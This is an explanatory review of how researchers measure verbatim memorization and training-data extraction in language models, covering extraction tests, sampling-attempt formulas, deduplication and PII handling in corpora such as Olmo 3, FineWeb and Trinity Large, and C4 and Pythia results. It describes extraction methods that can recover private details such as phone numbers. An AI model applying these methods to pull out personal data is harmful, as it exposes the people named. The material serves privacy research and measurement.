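# Memorization and training-data extraction in language models trained on deduplicated, filtered and synthetic text

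## How memorization is measured

Large language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, including software licences, Bible verses, paragraphs of novels and the contact details of private individuals. Researchers call the storage of this text memorization. It matters for privacy, for copyright, and for understanding how much of a model's ability comes from general patterns and how much from particular documents.

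A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. During pretraining, the longest stage of its training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens long. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually followed more probable. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The training procedure is not designed to store whole passages, but for reasons researchers only partly understand, it makes every token in some passages so probable that the model reproduces them exactly.

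Much of the public evidence on how often language models memorize training data comes from older open models. The best known are the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study. They were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte mixture of web pages, books, code and other text that was lightly cleaned by today's standards. Developers now remove duplicates and personal details, repeat favoured sources several times during training, and replace some web text with versions that another model has reworded or written. Whether the memorization rates measured on older models carry over to models trained on such heavily curated text depends partly on the data and partly on what "rate" means, because researchers use the word for several different measurements.

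### The standard test

A model has memorized a training passage verbatim when it has stored the passage so well that it gives the exact wording a far higher probability than it gives comparable unseen text. Extraction is narrower because it also requires prompting the model to output the passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model may have memorized a passage that no known prompt extracts. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show whether the model memorized the passage.

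*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares other definitions. One of them, counterfactual memorization, compares a model that saw a passage in training with a model that did not. This isolates the effect of the passage, but it can require training hundreds or thousands of models. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, rejected it as impractical for that reason and chose a test that needs only one model and its training data. For example, if the data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model, given "My phone number is", continues with that number, the number counts as extractable.

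This test now goes by the name of discoverable extraction. In its usual form it runs as follows.

1. Take a run of 100 tokens from the training data and cut it in the middle.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens exactly as they stand in the data.
3. Let the model write 50 more, taking the most probable token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same output every time.
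4. Compare the result with the 50 tokens that really came next. If all 50 agree, the passage counts as extracted.

Repeating this over many thousands of passages gives a percentage, which depends on the length of the opening and, even more, on how the passages are chosen. A longer opening brings out more passages because it narrows down what can follow. Some studies use 32 tokens on each side instead of 50, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. Carlini and colleagues drew one sample uniformly from the training data to estimate how much of the corpus the model can reproduce, and another that deliberately over-represents repeated passages to show how memorization grows with repetition. The second sample produces much higher percentages, which do not measure the memorized share of the corpus.

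Discoverable extraction also requires the tester to have the training data. Outsiders usually do not have it, so they must work out what to type and how to recognize training text in the output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) studied extraction under these conditions. The researchers prompted models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and searched the output for long runs of text that also occur in the training set, which they used only to check the results. Where developers had not published a training set, the researchers searched nine terabytes of public web text instead. The amount of extracted training text measured this way is a minimum, because the search misses any training text outside that collection.

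The test with the true opening finds more passages than the outsider's method, but Nasr and colleagues used the outsider's method to recover some that the test had missed. They suspect that greedy decoding caused the misses.

### Exact matches, near matches and coincidences

Exact matching does not count a page of a novel as memorized if the model changes a single comma. Approximate matching allows a small share of tokens to differ, often up to 10%, or 5 tokens in a 50-token continuation. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The Hamming distance is simpler. It counts the positions at which the two texts differ, so a single inserted word can make everything after it count as different.

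Allowing approximate matches finds copying that an exact test misses. Shortening the required match can count coincidences as memorization, because fluent English writers and language models both sometimes produce ten tokens that already appear somewhere on the web. Nasr and colleagues set their minimum at 50 tokens after examining news articles published after a large training set was collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

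A long match alone doesn't show that a model memorized a passage, because some long passages are predictable. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) divides the passages that models reproduce into three kinds. Recitation covers text that occurs many times in the training data, such as licences and liturgy. Reconstruction covers patterns with one obvious continuation, such as a numbered list or a repeated phrase. A model can reconstruct a sequence perfectly without having seen it, so counting it as memorized inflates the result. Recollection covers the remaining text, which is neither common nor formulaic. It matters most for privacy, since a private detail will often occur only a few times.

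Researchers also disagree about what it means for a passage to be "in" the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines membership by the runs of tokens a passage shares with the training data, and argues that models can complete passages exactly even when the data do not contain them by that definition. Near-duplicates complicate the argument, because a model has effectively seen a passage that differs from a training document by only a few tokens. Researchers try to settle such cases with a matched comparison, running the same test on similar text the model never saw.

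### How many attempts it takes

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so a test that uses it records only whether the model reproduced the passage. Most deployed models instead sample, picking among the probable tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different text each time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a training passage that greedy decoding misses. The most probable token was the correct one 36 times in a row, but at the next position the correct token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. Under sampling, the model would produce the whole true continuation 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

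Probabilistic extraction measures that chance directly. The tester runs the known passage through the model once and multiplies together the probability of each true token given everything before it, which avoids sampling thousands of times. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%. They count a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token, a level that ordinary unseen prose rarely comes near.

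From the probability of one attempt follows the chance of success over many. Let p be the probability that one attempt produces the passage. The probability that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that the passage appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a probability of p = 0.001 of generating a passage on each attempt, the passage appears once per thousand attempts on average. The chance that it never appears in a thousand attempts is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 3,000 attempts.

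Whether 3,000 attempts is a lot depends on what is at stake. Hayes and colleagues set no general limit, because a number that would be tolerable for a stock phrase may not be for a phone number. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so a correct one is as useful on the thousandth attempt as on the first. A provider can make the search harder by limiting how many queries a user may send. The formula also shows when a passage is impractical to extract by sampling. If p = 10^−21, a 95% chance of success takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. The passage still counts as memorized if p is far above the probability of comparable unseen text.

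Approximate matching and probabilistic extraction can be combined, though this takes more computation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gain with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation has a probability of 0.1431 in the model they use. Two slightly altered versions have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of getting one of the three is about 36%. Checking every altered version is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens out of 50. The researchers follow only the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that stay close to the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability and takes about as much computation as generating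 20 samples, whereas reliable random sampling can take about 100,000 samples.

### Four quantities that share a name

In headlines and court filings, "how much" a model memorizes can refer to at least four quantities: the share of training passages memorized, the share of output copied from training data, the number of distinct passages recovered, and the extent to which facts can be recovered in different wording.

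Different measures of memorization can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a corpus of one million passages includes 1,000 identical copies of a software licence and one email signature with a private phone number, and the model has memorized only the licence and the signature. The share of training passages memorized is about 0.1%, nearly all of it licence, while the number of distinct passages memorized is two. The share of output that is copied could vary widely, depending on how often users ask for licences. If the developer removes the 999 surplus copies and the model still memorizes both texts, the share of training passages memorized falls by a factor of about 500, but the owner of the phone number is no safer.

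The share of training passages that a model reproduces is useful for comparing models, provided that the test and the sampling are the same. It has two weaknesses as a measure of privacy. First, an average over random passages gives little information about any one document or person. Cooper and colleagues make the same objection in their study of books, because a copyright claim concerns a particular work. Second, the measure assumes that the attacker already has the true opening of the passage.

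Memorization can also be measured as the share of a model's output that reproduces existing text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured this share under ordinary requests, such as for a tutorial or a travel post. They counted the share of characters that belong to a string of at least 50 characters found verbatim on the web, excluded text supplied by the user's prompt, and ran the same count on texts that people had written for similar tasks. The human baseline is essential because 50-character strings, which are much shorter than 50-token ones, include common idioms as well as rare text. The measure captures copied text that users may pass on without knowing it. However, it does not distinguish a stock phrase from a home address, and a model that repeatedly printed one licence would score very badly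 while revealing almost nothing.

Counting distinct passages avoids that distortion and comes closer to measuring what an attacker would obtain. But the count grows with the amount of text generated. Nasr and colleagues found that one model can produce more memorized passages than another in a small sample but fewer in a larger one, so a count is hard to interpret without the sample size. They also count 50-token strings rather than documents, so a copied run of 60 tokens contains eleven different strings. Finding out whether the strings include personal information takes a separate search through the output.

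Fact recovery is the measure closest to the harm, because a leaked birth date does the same damage however it is worded, but it needs a different test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) test whether a model can supply a missing detail from a short biography, such as the person's university. The easiest prompt contains nearly the whole biography, and the hardest contains only the name. The model either completes the sentence or chooses among candidate answers. An attacker who knows only a name faces the hardest version, so a model's success with nearly the whole biography is weak evidence that such an attacker would succeed. A failed test doesn't prove that the fact is safe, because a different question might have recovered it, so Wei and colleagues treat their results as minimum values.

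Because facts are short, a model can produce one by coincidence. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) tested whether models could produce an email address when given either the text that preceded it in training or the owner's name. A model given the name may be guessing, since many addresses consist of a first name, a last name and an employer's domain. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend this objection to prompts that use the preceding text, which may also contain the name, or a fax number that differs by a digit or two from the phone number being sought. They therefore measure how much of the answer the prompt gives away, and count a recovery as evidence of memorization only when that overlap is low. A correct guess can still expose someone, but it does not show that the model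 stored the address, and removing the address from the training data would not prevent the guess.

The four quantities do not measure every threat to privacy. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, list several others, including leaked chat logs, models that infer a person's location or age from harmless-looking text, and agents that gather scattered details from the live web. In one of their examples, a research tool found the name of someone's cat, the kind of detail used in password-recovery questions, in a comment on a web page. Because the tool looked the name up, no change to the training data would have prevented this.

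## Trinity Large: what a heavily curated training corpus contains

Trinity Large is a model with 400 billion weights that the American company Arcee AI released for download in January 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, assembled the mix and used language models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data. About 6.5 trillion of these tokens are reworded web text, about 1 trillion are non-English text, and about 800 billion are code.

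Sirovatka and colleagues do not say how much of the 17 trillion tokens was synthetic. If the 20-trillion-token mix included all the generated text exactly once, that text would make up about 40% of it. The true share could be higher or lower, since developers often use only part of a dataset or repeat it.

Their account of the data also leaves out deduplication and the removal of personal information. Other open projects document the early steps of curation more fully. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its model family of the same name, gives the number of documents left after each step. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company Hugging Face built a public web corpus of 15 trillion tokens and tested the main choices it made.

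### From crawl to training batch

Suppose a beekeeping club's web page has a 600-word guide to inspecting hives, followed by the secretary's name, email address and phone number. The process below combines steps from several projects, which apply them in different orders.

Most pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots collected since 2007. It stores each page as code, including menus and cookie notices, so an extraction program first pulls out the main text. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, contain too many symbols, repeat the same text or are in an unwanted language. The Olmo developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots and had 38.8 billion left after applying these rules. The beekeeping guide passes them because it is a normal page of English prose.

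The next step, exact deduplication, computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each document and keeps one document per hash. Common Crawl revisits pages that have not changed, so the guide may be in the archive dozens of times. In the Olmo data, this step reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, so each text had appeared three times on average. However, if the club corrected a date on the page, the two versions have different hashes and both remain.

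Fuzzy deduplication catches such near-duplicates, usually with a method called MinHash. In the FineWeb version, a program splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. The program then computes 112 hashes per document, designed so that each one agrees between two documents with probability s. It arranges them in 14 groups of 8 and treats the documents as duplicates if all 8 hashes agree in at least one group. A single group agrees completely with probability s^8, so the chance of catching the pair is

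1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

The program has about a 5% chance of catching two documents that are 50% similar, a 77% chance at 75% similarity, and a 99% chance at 85%. Two versions of the guide that differ in one word are about 98% similar, so the program will almost certainly catch them. But two otherwise different 600-word pages that quote the same 100-word passage are about 9% similar, and the chance of catching them is less than one in ten million. Comparing whole documents therefore misses most passages that are repeated across otherwise different documents.

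For that reason the Olmo developers added a third step, which removes the extra copies of any repeated string of at least 500 bytes (roughly 100 tokens of English). This step removed few of the 9.8 billion documents left after fuzzy deduplication, but it removed 14% of the remaining text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an older web corpus whose developers set a stricter limit, removing any match of more than 50 consecutive tokens.

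The Olmo classifiers then assigned each remaining web page to one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality levels, which gave 480 groups that the developers could include, drop or repeat. A clear practical guide would probably get a high quality score.

Developers handle personal information in different ways. The Olmo team removed whole documents containing it from a collection of academic PDFs, but the main steps they list for web pages include no equivalent. The South Korean company SK Telecom keeps the document and masks the details. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a program that replaces mainly email addresses and numeric identifiers, such as phone numbers, with placeholders showing the type of detail removed. This approach would remove the secretary's email address and phone number from the guide but probably leave the name.

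Rephrasing changes the guide most. DatologyAI selected high-quality web pages and had language models turn them into questions and answers, give them a more instructive tone, or restructure them to pack in more information. The guide might become a short exchange in which someone asks how often to open a hive in May and learns that once a week is enough. This keeps the advice but replaces most of the sentences, and experiments on paraphrases test how that affects memorization. If no one has masked the phone number before this step, the rewriting model may copy it into the new text. Sirovatka and colleagues do not say whether the original pages also stayed in the training data, or how many rewrites each page received.

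Finally, the training program joins documents into fixed-length sequences and groups these into batches, updating the model's weights once per batch. Trinity Large used sequences of 8,192 tokens. For most of the run, each batch had 16,384 sequences, or about 134 million tokens. One copy of the guide, at about 800 tokens, makes up about 1/170,000 of such a batch.

### How this differs from the Pile

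The Pile's web pages went through an early version of the same process. Penedo and colleagues report that its builders took pages from one Common Crawl snapshot, detected their language, stripped out boilerplate, used a classifier to drop pages unlike those in an earlier curated collection, and removed near-duplicates with MinHash. The builders did not use a language model to reword any of the Pile's text, from the web or elsewhere.

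Corpus sizes are easier to compare in bytes than in tokens, because models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The Olmo web pages were 36.5 terabytes after deduplication, about 44 times the Pile's 825 gigabytes. Trinity Large's tokenizer averages 4.8 bytes per token on English web text and about 4 on French. At those rates, 17 trillion tokens are about 80 to 100 times the size of the Pile.

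Access to the training corpus matters as much as size for measuring memorization. Anyone with the Pile can run the standard extraction test on a Pythia model. The Olmo developers also release their training mixes, so anyone can run the same test on Olmo 3. Arcee published Trinity Large's weights, but its report does not announce a release of the training corpus, which outsiders would need to run the test.

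### Why curated data still repeats

Removing duplicates lets developers choose which text to repeat, and they repeat the text they value most. The Olmo developers say they deduplicated aggressively so that they could later reintroduce repetition, concentrated in high-quality documents. The table compares the number of tokens available from each source with the number in the final mix for the first and longest stage of training.

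| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the mix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

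A ratio above 1 means that text from the source was repeated. The model trained on the average mathematical page more than four times, while nearly half of the web text went unused. A source with a ratio below 1 can also include repeated pages, because the developers could drop its weakest pages and use the best ones several times.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, followed a similar policy for a smaller model focused on code. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, trained the model on its raw code three times and repeated no dataset more than four times, because they found no gains from further repetition. This limit doesn't cover copies within a dataset. They deduplicated the code file by file, so a licence notice at the top of a thousand different files would still appear a thousand times in each pass.

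Curation also changes when the best data appears in training. Kojic and colleagues call the usual approach "web early, curated late". Between their first and last phases, web and general text fell from 70% to 23% of tokens, while code rose from 23% to 59%. Trinity Large's mix has three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, and the later ones contain more code, mathematics and science and higher-quality text. The Olmo developers hold back small, valuable sources and question-and-answer data for a later stage, where a small dataset can have more influence. To test whether late exposure also makes a passage easier to extract, researchers plant text at known points in training.

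Some repetition remains because developers deduplicate only within parts of a corpus. Penedo and colleagues first ran fuzzy deduplication across all 96 of their snapshots, which cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Models trained on the result scored little better than models trained on the data with duplicates. To find out why, they trained one model on the text that deduplication had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The second model performed better. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so removing every earlier copy left the 2013 snapshot with too much advertising and too many keyword lists.

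They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which kept 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores on the benchmarks they used to judge the choice. This is sensible if the goal is a capable model, but it makes memorization more likely because copies in different snapshots are not removed. If the beekeeping guide stayed unchanged through 40 snapshots, 40 copies could survive, whereas deduplication across all the snapshots would aim to leave one. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that snapshots overlap heavily because the crawler revisits pages that have not changed.

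The same problem arises between sources. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) explains that developers often deduplicate each source separately to save memory and effort, which leaves any text that two sources share. Even in the thorough Olmo process, developers removed repeated strings separately in 57 portions of the data, so a passage could in principle survive once in each. A developer's description of a corpus as "deduplicated" is therefore weak evidence of how many copies of a given passage remain.

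### Shared datasets, different recipes

Few developers build their whole corpus themselves. The South Korean company Motif Technologies trained a model with 314 billion weights on about 12.5 trillion tokens. According to the company's *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that corpus comes from Nemotron, a collection of pretraining datasets that NVIDIA publishes. Nemotron is also the largest source of SK Telecom's 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text.

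When several developers use the same dataset, they inherit the same decisions about duplicates and personal information. SK Telecom masks personal details only in the text it collects itself. It uses public datasets unchanged, reasoning that their publishers have already dealt with personal information. People named on English web pages therefore depend mostly on NVIDIA and other dataset publishers for protection.

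Sharing also helps researchers, because outsiders could take passages from the public Nemotron data and test whether Motif 3 completes them, even though Motif Technologies has not published its full corpus. The test would be imperfect because the company filtered some of the Nemotron data further, so a passage that the model fails to complete may never have been in its training data.

Developers use the shared material in very different ways. Motif Technologies changed its mix gradually throughout training, starting with 19 datasets and ending with 57. SK Telecom trained in distinct stages and drew 3.68 trillion unique tokens of English web text in the first but only 0.22 trillion in the second, after raising its quality thresholds. The use of synthetic text varies even more. None of the six sources in the main Olmo 3 mix is synthetic, while synthetic text may make up about 40% of Trinity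 Large's. A memorization rate measured for one "modern" corpus may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for another.

### What closed developers disclose

The companies behind the most widely used models publish much less. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this, meant as a common minimum. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". The form has sections on copyright opt-outs and illegal content but none on deduplication, personal information or repetition, so disclosing these is voluntary.

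Three summaries show the result: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its downloadable Gemma 4 models.

| | Gemma 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | No names | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
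| Deduplication | Yes, no method | Yes, no method | No mention |
| Removal of personal information | No mention | Filtering to "reduce" it, no method | No mention |
| Source of synthetic data | Gemini 3 models | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and other models | Unnamed models |
| Synthetic share of the text | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Repetition of sources | No mention | No mention | No mention |

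A missing entry does not mean that the developer skipped the step. For example, Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 does not mention deduplication, but Anthropic's system card for two related models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists deduplication among the methods used to clean their data.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. As of December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but for which AIAL found none. AIAL gives Gemma 4 and GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C. In *Gemma 4* (2026), AIAL criticizes Google for giving a general description of sectors and languages when asked to name datasets. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it objects that Anthropic describes no individual dataset besides Common Crawl and does not list the models that generated its synthetic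 data. Fuller disclosure is possible, since the French company Pleias received an A+ for two small models and the Swiss AI Initiative received an A for its open model Apertus.

According to these documents, OpenAI and Anthropic each used more than 10 trillion tokens of text to train the models above. Both companies and Google used synthetic data, and all three deduplicated the training data of at least some recent models. OpenAI also filters its data to reduce personal information.

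Other common beliefs about these corpora are inferences from open projects. Nearly every detailed report describes repeating favoured sources and saving some of the best data for late in training, and the reasons for both practices apply to any developer, so closed developers probably do the same. It is less certain that they reword web pages on the scale of Trinity Large. OpenAI says it uses specialized generating models to add data in areas where it is scarce. That is a narrower purpose than rewriting trillions of tokens of ordinary web text, although the summary does not rule that out.

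The summaries give no good basis for inferring whether a developer deduplicates across all its sources or within each one, which identifiers its filters catch and how often the filters fail, or how many times a particular book or web page appeared in training.

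## C4 and Pythia: what removing duplicates achieved

The best-known evidence that removing duplicates reduces memorization comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-weight models on different versions of C4, a public corpus of 360 million English web documents. C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs by comparing hashes, but Lee and colleagues still found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times.

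The first model was trained on the original C4. For the second, the researchers removed near-duplicate documents. They found likely pairs with MinHash and counted two documents as duplicates if changing less than 20% of the tokens would turn one into the other. About 3% of the training documents were near-duplicates. Many were pages generated from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the airports and months. The largest cluster contained 250,933 documents.

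For the third model, they removed repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, even from documents that were otherwise different. They found these strings by sorting every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts identical strings next to each other. Removing the repeats cut about 7% of C4's tokens.

Each model then generated 100,000 unprompted samples of up to 512 tokens. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token sequence that appears verbatim in the training data.

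| Training data | Copied output after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 unchanged | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass over the data, removing duplicate documents cut copying by a factor of 10, and removing repeated strings cut it by a factor of 14. After two passes, the factors were about 6 and 9, because copying rose in both deduplicated models and fell in the original. Lee and colleagues trained only one model of this size on each version of the data, so some of the change between passes may be due to chance, but a tenfold gap is too large to explain that way. The deduplicated models predicted unseen text about as well as the original.

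### Why a few duplicates matter so much

Removing 3% of the documents cut copied output by about 90%. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) offers an explanation. It compares how often each 100-character string occurs in a training set with how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights produced it without a prompt. On average, a string with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often in the output as a string with one, rather than the ten times expected if output were proportional to the number of copies. A cubic relationship would give that figure, and doubling the number of copies would then make a string eight times as common in the output. Most copied output therefore comes from the most repeated text, so removing a few huge clusters of template pages eliminates most of it.

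Kandpal and colleagues also tested two of the C4 models again, one trained on the original data and one trained on the data with repeated strings removed. In a million samples from each, the original model produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from its training data and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Because the models are the same, this is not an independent replication. But it rules out the possibility that the first result merely reflected the model no longer repeating a single advertisement, since that would have caused a much smaller drop in distinct strings.

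In the smallest model studied, training for twice as many passes over the data also led the model to regenerate about three times as much of its training text, whether a string appeared once in the data or hundreds of times.

Carlini and colleagues studied repetition with the standard test, prompting models with the true opening of a passage. Most of their results come from GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights trained on the Pile. In their sample weighted towards repeated passages, the share of passages extracted rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. It also rose steadily each time the number of copies multiplied. For the largest model, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33% to 65%.

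Larger models predict all text better, so their higher completion rate does not by itself show memorization. As a control, GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text, received the same prompts. The 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The rates were much lower on a random sample of the Pile. With 950-token prompts, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of those passages and GPT-2 completed 2%.

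The steady growth Carlini and colleagues found is compatible with the thousandfold jump in unprompted output, although it looks slower. The share of passages that a model completes cannot exceed 100%, while the probability that it writes a given passage with no prompt starts out so small that it can grow a thousandfold.

Carlini and colleagues then ran their test on all three C4 models, grouping passages by how often they occurred in the original corpus. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, the original model completed 3.6% and the model trained without repeated strings completed 1.2%. This threefold reduction is much smaller than the reduction in unprompted output, partly because prompting a model with a passage's real opening can bring out text it would almost never write unprompted. Deduplication did not help above about 100 copies, and passages with at least 408 copies were still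 the easiest to extract. The researchers suspect that the deduplication was incomplete, because exact search misses near-duplicates and every practical definition of a duplicate lets some copies through.

They also tested OPT, a model family that Meta trained on a deduplicated corpus overlapping with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion weights completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. This could be because of careful curation or because many of the tested passages were missing from OPT's data. The researchers could not tell which without access to that data.

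### Pythia with and without duplicates

The Pythia models avoid that problem because their training data are public and each size comes in two versions. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, once on the original Pile and once on a copy from which they had removed near-duplicate documents with MinHash.

The Pile contains a lot of repetition, some of it deliberate. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a report on an earlier EleutherAI model, explains that the Pile's builders upsampled some sources, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. Deduplication shrank the corpus by 38%, from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. The C4 results suggest that this would greatly reduce memorization.

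In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. The standard model with 12 billion weights did so for 1.62% of the sequences. The models trained on deduplicated data memorized only slightly less than their standard counterparts.

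The comparison is confounded, as the researchers note, because every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of the size of its corpus. The standard models trained on about 90% of the Pile once, while the deduplicated models trained on their whole corpus once and about 45% of it a second time. Removing duplicates should reduce memorization and repeating documents should increase it, so the small difference between the two versions could be the sum of two larger, opposing effects.

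It is hard to count the passages that appeared twice in a model's training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that the training program joined shuffled documents and cut the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. The second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. A passage that opened a sequence in the first pass could fall in the middle of one in the second, so a search for repeated sequences would miss it.

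How often a passage appeared in the training data seems to affect memorization more than when it appeared. The Pythia developers found that in both versions of the 12-billion-parameter model, memorized sequences were spread almost evenly from the start of training to the end. They had expected the model to memorize more of the text it was trained on last.

Researchers can partly remove the confound by comparing models at an earlier step, because the developers saved each model about every 2 billion tokens. After 98,000 steps, a deduplicated model had read about 206 billion tokens, just short of one full pass through its corpus. A standard model at the same step had also read nothing twice, apart from the duplicates in its data. The two would still differ in coverage, because the standard model had read only about 62% of its corpus.

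### How copied output can rise after deduplication

Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of Pythia model with the outsider's method, which uses short snippets from Wikipedia as prompts, and generated a billion tokens from each.

| Model | Copied share of output | Distinct 50-token passages | Estimated total passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
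| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

In both pairs, the deduplicated model copied more of its output and produced slightly more distinct passages. The last column estimates how many distinct passages would appear if sampling continued indefinitely, based on how often the passages already found recur. This estimate is a loose minimum. For the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights, the same method gave 3.6 million, but generating 500 times as much text produced more than 30 million. The estimated total is 5% lower for the deduplicated model in the smaller pair and 190 passages lower in the larger pair, which is effectively no change.

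These differences are small compared with those between model families. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights was also trained on the Pile, but Nasr and colleagues found that it copied only 0.160% of its output, about a third of the rate for the similar-sized Pythia model. Lee and colleagues had reported more than 5% for the same GPT-Neo model, using different samples. Nasr and colleagues discarded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers, which may explain part of the gap. Because each version was trained only once, the 9% increase in the larger Pythia pair is weak evidence that deduplication increased copying, though it is better evidence that deduplication did not greatly reduce it.

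Nasr and colleagues leave the cause open, but it may be the fixed length of training. When developers remove text and train for just as long, the model trains more often on the text that remains. A standard Pythia model made 0.90 passes over its corpus and a deduplicated one made 1.45, so the deduplicated model trained about 1.6 times as often on any passage that had lost no copies. It trained less often on a passage only if deduplication had removed more than 38% of that passage's copies.

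Suppose the Pile contained three identical copies of a news article, and a copyright notice at the foot of 10,000 otherwise different pages. The standard model would train on the article 2.7 times on average and the deduplicated model 1.45 times. But removing near-duplicate documents would leave all 10,000 notices, so training on the notice would rise from about 9,000 times to 14,500. Kandpal and colleagues found that passages appeared in the output three times as often with each doubling of passes. If this also held for Pythia, passages that kept all their copies would appear about twice as often, which could offset a large reduction in passages that lost copies.

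The share of training data memorized can fall at the same time, because every copy of a text counts towards it, as in the earlier example of the software licence. Removing surplus copies of memorized texts lowers the share, but the model can still produce those texts, and may do so more often if it was trained on them more times.

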